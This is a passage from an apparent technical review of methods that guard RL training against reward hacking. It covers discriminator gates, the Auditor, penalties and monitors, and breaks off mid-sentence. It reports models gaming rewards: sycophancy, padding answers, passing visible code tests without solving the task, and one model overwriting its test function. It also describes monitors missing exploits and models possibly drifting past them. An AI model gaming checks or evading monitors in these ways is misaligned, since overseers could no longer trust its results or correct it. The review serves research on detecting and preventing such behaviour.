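A gate needs a detector that can judge single answers. If a detector only recognises that a whole run has gone wrong, engineers can still use it to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping early this way gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate than training it with a KL penalty. But once training stops, the model can no longer learn from its sound answers.

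### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) gate a reward model with a discriminator they call the Auditor. Its input is not the answer itself but the 4,096 numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score. Two answers can earn the same score for different reasons, and these internal activations may reflect a difference that the score doesn't. The Auditor, a network with 25 to 50 million parameters, uses them to estimate A, the probability that the answer is genuine. It can't detect a feature of an answer that the reward model's activations don't register.

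The examples of genuine answers are the preferred answers in the human comparisons that trained the reward model. These are almost the ideal reference data, which would also include the rejected answers. The examples of exploits come from a second language model, which learns to earn high rewards without alerting the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues alternate between training this model and training the Auditor, with update limits and a replay buffer similar to those in GAPT and VARL. The buffer admits only high-scoring answers that the Auditor classified as genuine, so it collects the Auditor's mistakes. The prompts for both classes come from the same distribution, so the Auditor cannot separate the classes by topic.

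Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train the language model they actually want to improve, using the reward

R_gated = R · A^γ

together with a KL penalty. The exponent γ sets the severity of the gate. They tested the Auditor on 500 preferred answers and 500 known exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model gave the two groups nearly the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.82 for the preferred answers and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, separated them less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. At γ = 2, confidences of 0.82 and 0.19 give multipliers of 0.67 and 0.04, the figures in the example above.

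Once the Auditor is frozen, R · A^γ is another learned scorer, and a generator can search for its errors too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) raises this objection to any reward that includes a monitor. Beigi and colleagues reply that the exploit-seeking model has already attacked the Auditor harder than ordinary training will. This is plausible when the trained model has similar ability to the exploit-seeking model, as in their experiments, where both start from the same model, but it is less reassuring if the training run is much longer or the trained model is more capable.

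### Results on sycophancy, length and code

The experiments covered three kinds of reward hacking. The first is sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the length task, the reward model favours long answers, and ROUGE-L measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference text. In the coding task, the model can see the tests and pass them without solving the problem. GPT-4 judged which solutions did this, and Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the first attempt passes hidden tests.

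The table gives averages over three runs with Llama-2-7B. Among the baselines, ODIN separates length from quality inside the reward model, InfoRM trains the reward model to discard irrelevant information, and the ensemble averages several reward models. The outlier filter removes answers whose reward is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Gaming (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
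|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| No guard | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Outlier filter | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
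| Auditor gate | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

The gate kept all the helpfulness that unguarded training had gained, while the other methods lost between 9 and 27 points of it. Sycophancy returned almost to its starting level, but gaming remained at 19.6%, more than four times the original 4.2%. The gains in Pass@1 and ROUGE-L over unguarded training were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gate reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4% and gaming from 56.9% to 18.4%.

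The comparison somewhat favours the gate, because Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on exploits from the same task and chose γ separately for code. The gaming rate also depends on GPT-4's judgement. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked several detectors of code gaming against human review in *EvilGenie* and found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. This makes the large difference between 61.3% and 19.6% believable, although GPT-4 may still have misclassified borderline solutions.

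### Negatives, severity and transfer

The exploit examples need to be real exploits. When Beigi and colleagues trained the exploit-seeking model on the gated reward, the share of its answers that they could verify as exploits fell from 71% to 44%. The gated reward is also high for good answers, so the model drifted towards writing those. If such answers enter the Auditor's training set as exploits, the Auditor learns to treat good answers as suspect. With this change, the final sycophancy rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. Using a replay buffer of 250 answers instead of 1,000 also raised gaming, from 18.4% to 25.0%.

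The training loss made a larger difference. Besides the usual classification loss, the Auditor is trained with a contrastive loss that pulls examples of the same class together in its internal representation. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.76 and raised gaming to 26.2%. With the weakest version tested, the AUC was 0.70 and the gaming rate was 42.6%. A fairly small drop in detection accuracy can therefore remove much of the protection against gaming.

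Beigi and colleagues varied γ from 0, which removes the gate, to 8. Helpfulness and ROUGE-L were highest at γ = 2, and Pass@1 at γ = 3. Performance fell beyond those values, probably because a severe gate also separates sound answers from one another. For two sound answers with confidences of 0.95 and 0.82, the first answer's multiplier is 1.3 times the second's at γ = 2. At γ = 8, it is 3.2 times as large, and the model learns mainly to score well with the Auditor.

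An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits with an AUC of 0.77, and one trained on length exploits detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.75. Auditors transferred poorly between either of these and code gaming, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reward model's activations, where sycophantic and padded answers occupied almost the same region and gamed code formed a separate cluster.

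Yet a gate using the sycophancy Auditor, whose AUC on code was only 0.58, lowered gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Detection may not explain all of this drop. Multiplying every reward by a fraction also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and the KL baseline in the table reached almost the same gaming rate, 48.5%. A run that multiplied all rewards by the gate's average multiplier would separate the two effects. Detection probably accounts for more of the benefit for sycophancy and length, where the transferred gates did much better than the KL penalty.

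### How many flags are right

Beigi and colleagues also report an average false alarm rate of 6.8% and an average miss rate of 8.6%. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common exploits are. Among 10,000 answers of which 26% are exploits, a detector with these error rates catches 2,376 exploits and wrongly flags 503 sound answers, so 82.5% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are exploits, it catches 91 and wrongly flags 673 sound answers, so about 12% of its flags are correct.

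During training, the proportion of exploits can change far more than this. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that tested its code. Before training, it did this or tried to 0.09% of the time. Afterwards, it succeeded about 79% of the time. Over that range, the share of flags that were correct would rise from about 1% to 98%, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

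False alarms waste time when a person reviews flagged answers, but they teach a model in training the wrong lessons. A gate that penalises sound answers at random mostly adds noise, while one that consistently penalises a sound but unusual style will teach the model to avoid that style. Misses can be worse, because training reinforces the bad answers that the gate misses. In the runs of *Steering RL Training* that ended in reward hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. There were too few such runs to prove that the model had learned to evade the monitor. In one run, though, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the monitor, a language-model judge, was less accurate on long answers.

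The Auditor's reported error rates are hard to reconcile with its AUC. With 8.6% misses and 6.8% false alarms, the chance that the Auditor flags a randomly chosen exploit and passes a randomly chosen sound answer is 0.914 × 0.932, or 0.85. Whenever it does both, it ranks the exploit as more suspect, so the AUC must be at least 0.85. Beigi and colleagues report AUCs of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code, an average of 0.82. Swapping the two error rates wouldn't change the minimum. The error rates and AUCs probably come from different sets of answers or different versions of the Auditor.

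In the set of 1,000 answers described above, the genuine half came from the human preference data, as did the Auditor's own examples of genuine answers. If Beigi and colleagues tested for false alarms on a similar set, the 6.8% rate doesn't measure how often the Auditor flags sound answers written by the model in training. Those answers may resemble the exploit-seeking model's output because both models were trained from the same one. The improvement in helpfulness suggests that such false alarms weren't frequent enough to ruin training, but it doesn't show how frequent they were.

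These rates also depend on how answers are labeled. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tests another detector that reads a model's internal activations. It raised 14 false alarms under the rules used to label whole answers, but a language-model judge found reasoning about an exploit in ten of them. Those ten count as errors if engineers want to catch only completed exploits, but not if they also want to catch abandoned and failed ones.

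### The zero point of the reward

Multiplying by a small confidence lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. With γ = 1, a suspect answer with R = −2 and A = 0.1 gets a gated reward of −0.2, while a trusted answer with R = −1 and A = 0.9 gets −0.9. The suspect answer now ranks above the trusted one, despite its lower reward and confidence.

This mistake is easy to make with reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change how well the model fits the human choices. Suppose an exploit has R = 3 and A = 0.2, and a sound answer has R = 2 and A = 0.9. The gated rewards are 0.6 and 1.8, which favours the sound answer, as intended. Subtracting 4 from both scores changes the gated rewards to −0.2 and −1.8, which favours the exploit. Subtracting the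 group's average afterwards, as GRPO does, doesn't fix this, because the order has already changed.

Adding a large constant to the rewards causes a different problem. Adding 100 to both original scores makes the gated rewards 20.6 and 91.8. The exploit gets the lower reward, but the reward model has little influence, because a difference of 0.01 in confidence matters about as much as a whole point of reward. The constant therefore affects how strongly the gate changes rewards, as well as whether it raises or lowers them. Beigi and colleagues report rewards of about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. That scale would avoid negative values, but their formula doesn't guarantee it.

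One remedy is to convert the reward to a positive scale before applying the gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, do this with a reference answer to the same prompt:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(answer) − r(reference)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. Any constant added to r cancels. If the reference scores the same as the sound answer in the example, gating lowers the exploit's reward from 0.73 to 0.15 and the sound answer's from 0.5 to 0.45. However, the conversion shrinks differences between answers that score far above the reference. Answers that beat it by 4 and by 6 points get 0.98 and nearly 1.00, so the gate largely determines which ranks higher.

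Subtracting a penalty avoids the sign problem because the penalty always lowers the reward. *IR³* (2026) proposes several rules of this kind, using an estimate of how much of a reward comes from hacking. One rule subtracts that part from the reward. Another limits the average of that part and increases the penalty whenever the average exceeds the limit, much as LEON adjusts its penalty. But engineers have to set a penalty in the reward's units, and if an answer's reward is high enough, it will still be high after a fixed penalty is subtracted.

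### When neutral is the right answer

Pulling negative rewards towards zero can also be deliberate. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, use a gate when scoring solutions to mathematical problems that come with an image. A scorer gives each step a reward from −1 for wrong to 1 for right. The model that solves the problem lists the visual facts on which each step depends, such as the length of a side, and a separate model extracts facts from the image. The agreement between the two gives a reliability r between 0 and 1. For steps that depend on the image, the reward is multiplied by

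1 / (1 + exp(−10(r − 0.5))).

This factor is 0.95 at r = 0.8 and 0.05 at r = 0.2. At r = 0.2, a reward of −0.8 becomes −0.04, which in effect means "unknown". That makes sense when the score is unreliable, whether it is high or low. A detected exploit is different, because its training reward should be lower than that of an honest failure, or at least no higher.

It is hard to tell how much this gate contributes. Adding the method to six general-purpose judges raised their overall macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives right and wrong steps equal weight, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. But a step counts as right if its reward is above zero, and the gate multiplies the reward by a positive number, which can't change its sign. The gain must come from something else, most likely the extracted facts, which Wang and colleagues also gave to the judges.

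The gate can affect the result when the scorer ranks whole solutions, because the ranking depends on the size of each reward. With an 8-billion-parameter solver, choosing the best of eight solutions raised accuracy from 32.8% to 41.7%. A ranking that used only the signs of the rewards, and so ignored the gate, reached 41.0%. The two larger solvers showed similar differences of about one point.

Wang and colleagues apply the gate only to steps that the solver declares to be visual. People checked 1,780 steps and found that the solvers had failed to declare 5.9% of those that needed the image. These omissions do little harm in ranking, but a solver trained on the gated rewards could easily avoid the gate by leaving out the declaration.

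### Hard thresholds and smooth gates

A hard threshold gives an answer its full reward if A is above a chosen value and no reward otherwise. Yoshizawa and colleagues used such a rule for molecules. A hard threshold only requires the detector to put answers on the correct side of it, which helps when the exact confidences are unreliable. But all rejected answers get the same reward, so the generator can't learn which of them came closest to passing. A smooth gate such as A^γ preserves that information.

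The quantity compared with the threshold also matters. The outlier filter in the table above applies a hard threshold to the reward itself, and it reduced helpfulness from 76.8 to 50.3, probably because many of the highest scores were accurate.

Li and colleagues compared smooth and hard rules for a simpler kind of suspicion, excessive length. Their smooth rule multiplies the reward by

S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

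A small change in S changes the product R · S by R times as much, so a poor answer gains little from being short, while a good one gains more. Adding a bonus for brevity to the reward instead made the model shorten its answers at the expense of quality at every weight tried. In VARL, multiplication also worked better than addition on the number task.

In the hard version, Li and colleagues applied the length penalty only when the reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried led to lower rewards than training without length control, and the answers became shorter than those of the original model. They attribute this to the jump at the threshold, where a slightly better answer can trigger the penalty and end up with a lower reward. With the smooth rule, an 8-billion-parameter chat model improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while its average answer grew only from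 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Without length control, it reached 90.6 and averaged 2,343 tokens.

For chat, α is only 0.00133. An answer of average length then keeps 99.87% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. This small difference probably still affects training because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which is small once most answers easily beat the reference. The same division would magnify errors in A, which can easily reach several percentage points, whereas a length count is exact.

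Either kind of gate can also withhold reward from almost every answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends rewarding desirable behaviour only when the answer is correct, but warns that on very hard tasks this leaves the model with no reward to learn from. It suggests starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. For a discriminator, the equivalent warning sign is a confidence near zero on nearly every answer.

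### Penalising, discarding and asking people

Engineers can leave a suspect answer out of training instead of scaling down its reward. *Steering RL Training* compared this with subtracting a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, using monitors of different quality and three runs for each setting. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near 0% with penalties and reached 0.9% with discarding. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. Coding ability suffered less with discarding, by an average of 2.3 percentage points, because a false alarm then removes a sound answer from training without teaching the model to avoid it.

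A penalty fails if exploits still earn more on average than honest attempts. For example, if a correct solution earns 1, the monitor catches 90% of exploits and the penalty is 1, then caught exploits earn 0 and missed ones earn 1, an average of 0.1. Exploiting still earns more if honest attempts succeed less than 10% of the time. A multiplicative gate on positive rewards has the same limit, because it can't push a reward below zero however large γ is. Raising the penalty to 3 would lower the average exploit's reward to −1.7, but each false alarm would lower a correct solution's reward from 1 to −2. Under discarding, missed exploits keep their full reward and no penalties on caught ones offset it, which may be why discarding failed more often.

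The monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to which runs would succeed. A simple classifier of the model's activations was about 80% accurate, and a penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. A monitor made by flipping the correct labels of 10% of answers was 90% accurate, but hacking still occurred in one run of three. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the classifier may also have picked up early signs of hacking, which randomly flipped labels can't capture.

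A guard can also abstain and pass doubtful answers to a person. To decide when, engineers need to compare the cost of trusting an exploit with the benefit of trusting a sound answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses such a rule to teach language models when to decline a question. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p). If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

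q − (1 − q) · p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than p. By the same arithmetic, if trusting an exploit does nine times as much harm as trusting a sound answer does good, the guard should accept a score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be genuine.

The Auditor's confidence A equals that probability only if exploits are as common in use as in its training data. If the Auditor is well calibrated on equal numbers of genuine answers and exploits, the odds that an answer is genuine are A/(1 − A) times the ratio of genuine answers to exploits in use. The table below gives the results for the average exploit in the test above (A = 0.19) and the confidence an answer needs to reach the 90% standard.

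| Share of exploits in use | Chance that an answer with A = 0.19 is genuine | Confidence needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.08 |
| 26% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 79% | 6% | 0.97 |

A fixed threshold or a fixed γ is therefore likely to be too strict early in training, when exploits are rare, and too lenient once they have spread. Engineers can adjust it if they know the current share of exploits, which they can estimate through human review. Reviewers need to label a random sample of all answers, because a sample of flagged answers leaves out the exploits that the discriminator missed. With 200 labels, an estimate of 26% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of that size contains two exploits on average, and about one sample in seven contains none.

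## Why unfamiliar outputs and wrong scores are different things

All these guards use unfamiliarity as a sign that an output's score is wrong. Unfamiliar outputs often do get wrong scores, but a discriminator measures only familiarity. How well it predicts scoring errors depends on which features it uses, how far the generator must move from familiar outputs to improve, and who decides what counts as good.

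### Four combinations

| | Sound score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar output | A molecule without rings, like most of those in the LogP dataset | A padded answer that the scorer overrates because annotators favoured length |
| Unfamiliar output | The long hydrocarbon chain that GABO found, which deserved its high predicted score | A blurred video that a frozen reward model rates above real ones |

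A guard based on familiarity correctly accepts the ordinary molecule and flags the blurred video. It misses the padded answer and, if it is strict enough, wrongly flags the hydrocarbon chain.

Better training of the discriminator can't remove these mistakes. The ideal discriminator's output, p/(p + q), depends only on how common an answer is in the reference data (p) and among the generator's outputs (q). Suppose a company learns that its annotators approved hundreds of answers that misstate the refund policy. The scorer's high scores for those answers are now known to be wrong, but p and q haven't changed, so the discriminator's output hasn't either. Any link between unfamiliarity and scoring error is therefore an empirical fact about a particular scorer and its data.

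Errors in the labels are especially hard for a discriminator to catch because the outputs that carry them are part of the reference data, and the more common an error is there, the harder it is to catch. Suppose 30% of the reference answers are padded and the scorer has learned to overrate padding. If the generator also pads 30% of its answers, padding has no effect on D. If it pads every answer, D falls to 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, for padded answers in general. If only 0.1% of the reference answers were padded, the same generator would lower D to 0.001.

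Such errors are easy to find in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several known biases, including preferences for long answers regardless of their helpfulness, for exclamation marks and for bold text. None of these features would look odd in a chatbot's answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed the easy cues by using 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were matched for length and were all grammatical and factually accurate. Standard reward models then agreed with human preferences about as often as random guessing would. The texts were fluent answers from current language models, so a discriminator would probably not have flagged them.

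*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to collect speed boosts over and over instead of following the track. If the training data reward boosts, a reward model will learn to reward them too. A discriminator that judged single moves would not flag picking up a boost as unusual, but one that compared whole races would probably flag the repeated collecting.

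### Traces that have nothing to do with quality

A discriminator can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two samples, whether or not people care about it. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness". It can rely on artefacts that no viewer would notice. Its reward then pushes the generator towards videos that look real but may still be poor.

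Their experiments use a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and a reward model that scores the compressed, still noisy data from which the generator produces a video. When they froze the reward model and optimised the generator against it, the average reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. An extra loss that tied the generator to real videos slowed this down. With that loss, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through that run, the reward model gave generated videos an average score of 0.75 and real ones 0.55.

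CORE retrains the reward model on the generator's latest videos, with ten updates for each generator update. It also adds a third group of examples, real videos that carry a low-quality label, for instance because they are static or unstable. With h as the reward model's raw score, the loss is

average of log(1 + exp(h(generated) − h(good))) + 0.5 · average of log(1 + exp(h(poor) − h(good))).

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. The term with generated videos works like an ordinary discriminator's loss. The term with poor real videos requires the model to rank real videos by quality, which it can't do from realness alone. This term stays informative when generated videos become hard to tell from real ones. The loss never compares generated videos with poor real ones, so it doesn't determine which should score higher.

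CORE raised the generator's total on VBench, a benchmark of video quality, from 83.96 to 84.92, and its total on the newer VBench-2.0 from 56.3 to 58.0. On six measures from VBench, the average rose from 81.4 to 84.1, mostly because the movement score rose from 68 to 87. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and the subject's consistency from frame to frame fell from 96.4 to 92.9. Two runs in the appendix with the same components average only 81.0 and 81.4, so the gain may not be robust.

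It is also unclear how much the poor videos contributed, because the ablations vary the generator's objective instead. In some runs, Su and colleagues kept retraining the reward model, apparently with the same loss, but had the generator aim for a fixed high score. Movement first rose, then fell from 84 to 17 within 100 steps, leaving almost static videos. The poor videos therefore did not prevent the collapse by themselves, even though static videos are one of the faults they are meant to represent. The full method also changes the generator's objective. The generator gains nothing further once its score equals that of a real video for the same prompt, and another term pulls its internal features towards that video's.

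*From Explicit References to Scene Manifolds* (2026) takes a similar approach to judging images rendered from three-dimensional scenes. It argues that closeness to real images doesn't capture how bad an artefact looks, so it trains its discriminator to separate high-quality renderings from low-quality ones. It uses human ratings only to form the two groups. Such a discriminator is partly a second scorer. It is more relevant to quality than a detector of generated images, but it needs quality labels and can inherit their errors.

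### Choosing what the discriminator can see

Restricting the discriminator's input, as VARL and GAPT do, is another way to keep it from using irrelevant traces. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, did this for image generators. They trained a discriminator to tell photographs from a generator's images and used its log-odds as the reward, with a KL penalty and no other scorer. With exact log-odds and a penalty of strength 1, the ideal trained generator gives each image a probability proportional to

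π₀(x) · exp(log p(x) − log π₀(x)) = p(x),

which is the distribution of the photographs.

Their discriminator receives only the features that DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image model, computes from each image. Ideal training therefore makes the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL divergence, that gives its images the same distribution of features as the photographs. Any differences that the features don't capture remain unchanged.

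The restriction made a large difference. A discriminator with the same architecture, but trained from scratch on the images, reached 95% accuracy on held-out data and still produced the worst results of the four designs compared, so its accuracy didn't indicate how useful it would be as a reward. It may have relied on traces that viewers wouldn't notice, and its log-odds may also have been the wrong size, as in the density chasm.

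The choice of features also mattered. The table shows results for one generator with discriminators built on four image models. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of generated images' features with those of photographs' features, and lower is better.

| Generator | Distance in Inception features | Distance in DINOv2 features | Distance in DINOv3 features | Distance in SigLIP features |
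|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.43 | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| Trained with DINOv2 discriminator | 2.14 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
| Trained with DINOv3 discriminator | 3.02 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Trained with SigLIP discriminator | 2.34 | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 |
| Trained with Inception discriminator | 5.68 | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 |

Inception is an older model trained only to classify objects. A discriminator built on it hardly improved the generator, even when measured with Inception. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that Inception's features don't represent visual quality in a form that a simple discriminator can use.

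With DINOv2 features, all four trained generators also scored higher on four reward models trained on human comparisons, although the generators' own training had used no preference data. When the features capture what people care about, moving towards the reference data improves quality. But a generator could still exploit the discriminator. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave the discriminator's reward ten times the standard weight, the generator collapsed onto a few high-reward kinds of image unless they also penalised steep changes in the discriminator's output.

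Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) make the choice of features explicit for language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. They show that it can do no better than guessing exactly when expert and generated answers have the same average for each of these terms. Two sets of answers could meet that condition even if one contained many more factual errors, provided the errors did not lower its helpfulness ratings.

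PARED's discriminators separated expert answers, written by GPT-5.1, from a smaller model's answers with an AUC of 0.83 for adult readers and 0.91 for children. Yet when they ranked 16 answers from the smaller model, a judge preferred the top-ranked answer to a random one in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too similar for selection to help much. The task is also different, because a feature that separates expert answers from a model's may not separate the model's better answers from its worse ones.

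Length, one of the eight features, became a shortcut because the discriminator had learned to associate it with expertise. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator and trained a model against it, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the experts' answers averaged 532. The discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, meaning it rated the model's answer as more expert than the real expert's in about 92% of random pairs. Retraining the discriminator during the run kept answers near 648 tokens. The resulting model won 86% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 58% for the model trained with the frozen discriminator. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 84% for the frozen version and 85% for the retrained one. This repair was possible because the features had names and the weight on length was visible. A discriminator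 that reads raw text could rely on length in the same way, but there would be no visible weight on length to reveal it.

### Improvement also moves away from the data

A generator usually has to behave in new ways to improve, so a guard can flag improvement as drift. Opryshko and colleagues tested how serious this problem is for ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), a method that penalises a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, for moving away from a trusted policy. ORPO compares the two policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that they visit over time. They used four gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves around a board. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, the agent should collect diamonds, which earn it 1 point per step, and avoid rocks, which lose it 1 point. A switch on the board changes the observed reward for rocks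 to 10 without changing their true reward.

For each game they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and an oracle on the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty weight λ would rank the oracle above both other policies. Let J be a policy's observed reward and D its distance from the safe policy, with S, O and H for the safe, oracle and hacking policies. Each policy's penalised reward is J − λD. The oracle beats the safe policy if

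λ < (J_O − J_S) / D_O.

If the hacking policy is further from the safe one than the oracle is, the oracle beats it if

λ > (J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O).

The penalty has to be weak enough to allow the improvement and strong enough to prevent the hack. Suppose the safe policy scores 2, the oracle 5 and the hacking policy 10, at distances of 0, 1 and 2. The penalty weight λ would then have to be both below 3 and above 5, which is impossible. If the hacking policy were at distance 4, any weight between about 1.7 and 3 would work.

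A hard limit on distance wouldn't solve the problem. In the impossible case, a policy could hack in half of its episodes and play safely in the rest. Its distance from the safe policy would be at most 1, the same as the oracle's, but it would earn 6 on average, compared with the oracle's 5.

The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked. Opryshko and colleagues measured distance by the KL divergence and by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight than the KL divergence to behaviour that the safe policy rarely shows. Softmax policies choose better moves more often but are still quite random, while nearly greedy policies choose a random move 5% of the time and the best move otherwise.

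| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly greedy | Root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Nearly greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. Even this count favors the penalty, because it allows a different weight for every run and compares only three policies, whereas real training might find a fourth that beats the oracle. On the other hand, the games are tiny, and the distance counts even harmless changes in where the agent goes and what it does.

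Opryshko and colleagues also tried a filter that discarded any experience whose reward differed too much from the reward model's prediction. In Box Moving, the filter discarded useful data and the agent never reached the best policy. Their own method selects experiences by their effect on the agent rather than by how surprising they are. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well under the current reward and value estimates. This performed about as well as the oracle in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. But it needs initial data without hacking, and it would not catch the CoastRunners agent if the reward model had learned to reward boosts.

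The gridworld results seem to conflict with the large improvements under VARL and the Auditor's gate. One difference is the quality of the reference data. VARL's demonstrations for the number task came from a stronger model, as did PARED's expert answers, so moving towards the reference data was itself an improvement. In the gridworlds, the reference was the safe policy, and every improvement meant moving away from it.

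Another difference is that some discriminators respond little to the improvement. VARL trains its discriminator only on generated answers that pass the check, so passing does not make an answer look generated. The Auditor learns from examples of exploits, and its training set does not label answers as suspect just for being new. In the gridworld test's terms, such a discriminator reduces the oracle's distance much more than the hacking policy's. If the oracle's distance in the impossible example fell from 1 to 0.2, any weight between about 2.8 and 15 would work.

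These systems also had another source of information about quality. VARL's discriminator did little for bug fixing on its own. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while its correctness is only implicit.

There is less evidence that a guarded generator can surpass its reference data. The clearest examples are GABO's designs for the Branin and UTR tasks.

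### Reward models and generated text

Generated text can also score higher than human text simply because developers train language models to score well on reward models. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used the score of an existing 500-million-parameter reward model, without further training, to separate stories by GPT-4 from stories by people. The AUC was 0.93, so GPT-4's story outscored the human one in about 93% of random pairs. Averaged over stories, news and biomedical text, the AUC was 0.79. The separation was weaker for biomedical text, and stronger with a 7-billion-parameter reward model than with a 2-billion-parameter one from the same family.

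If a guard's reference data are human-written, the discriminator will tend to flag the highest-scoring texts even if their scores are right, because generated texts tend to have both a low D and a high score. A gate would then mostly penalise texts for being generated.

Whether the high scores are wrong depends on whose judgement defines the true score. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon had 28 trained writers compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges preferred the AI version. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI version in 62% of comparisons. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found the same split with 516 general readers. For prompted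 models, experts favoured the human excerpts for writing quality by almost eight to one, while general readers favoured the AI excerpts by 1.8 to one. A reward model that rates a prompted model's text highly is therefore wrong if experts define the true score but not if general readers do, and the discriminator's output is the same either way.

Later tests of language models as judges have given mixed results on whether they favour generated text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. When the language model rated both, it gave its own feedback higher marks than human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower marks. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite human documents and found that a language-model judge did not rate the new versions as more relevant to a search.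 One likely reason is that relevance depends on content, which rewriting mostly preserves, while ratings of feedback can depend more on style. Engineers can't know whether their own scorer has this bias without testing it.

### Testing a guard against fresh labels

A discriminator's accuracy measures how well it separates two sources, so engineers need new labels to find out whether it detects wrong scores. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) is a partial precedent. It tested whether the output of Pangram, an AI-text detector, predicted which expressions people would judge creative, and found no evidence that it did. Scores from a reward model for writing quality did predict those judgements. However, Pangram scored every AI text 100%, which left only small differences among the human texts to test. The study also measured creativity rather than a scorer's errors.

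A direct test of a guard could work as follows:

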